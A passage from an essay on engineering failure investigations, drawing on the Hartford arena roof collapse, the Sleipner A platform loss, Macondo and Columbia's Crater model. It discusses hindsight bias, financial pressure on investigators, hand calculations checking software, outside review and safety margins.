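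After a collapse, people examine only the structure that failed. Martin and Delatte mention a newspaper story, published four months after the Hartford arena's roof collapsed, which reported that ironworkers had vowed never to enter the finished building. By then, the workers may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they had been. Similarly, a Norwegian professor told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule could have seen that the Sleipner figures were wrong. Wackers replies that this is true only after someone has identified which wall to check.

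Money can influence what investigators look for. Statoil had ordered Sleipner A and needed a replacement quickly, so both Statoil and the builder wanted to find a specific fault they could correct. A claim for damages also focused on Norwegian Contractors and exempted its subcontractors. Wackers argues that these pressures drew attention to a few months of design work and away from earlier decisions. At Macondo, Halliburton and BP each favoured an explanation that put less blame on itself.

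### The checks investigators recommended

Collins and colleagues advise engineers to always do simple hand calculations, to check the computer's results and to understand the design. The replacement for Sleipner A shows this is practical. Correcting the software would have taken too long, so the designers used methods from the slide-rule era. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure by hand and most of it was built.

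Hand checks work best when engineers choose some of the places themselves instead of checking only those the software picks out. At Sleipner, calculating the force correctly might still not have prevented the failure, because the design rules also overestimated the wall's strength. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommends emphasizing basic mechanics more in teaching and coordinating early design better with computer analysis.

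LZA thought an outside review would probably have caught the flaws in the Hartford roof. But Sleipner A had outside reviewers and formal quality checks, and they did not prevent its loss. Reviewers would probably do better if they made their own rough estimate before seeing the computer's, as some experiments on automated advice suggest.

Martin and Delatte say that engineers should immediately investigate unexpected movement in a structure, and that the designer should inspect the site. A team could make the investigation harder to put off by deciding before construction how much extra sag would require them to stop work.

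CAIB's report lists the tested limits of Crater's inputs beside the values for Columbia and marks the values that fall outside them. Any simulator could print such a list with its results. But the Columbia engineers already knew that the foam was far too large for Crater and told McCormack so. A stated range of validity is more useful if it comes with a rule about what to do when an input falls outside it, such as photographing the wing.

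Engineers can also leave a margin for errors that nobody finds. Collins and colleagues calculated that the Sleipner wall could have withstood about 20 more metres of water if the steel ties lower in the wall had continued further up. The wall would still have fallen short of the 105 metres it was supposed to withstand, but it would have survived the planned 70.
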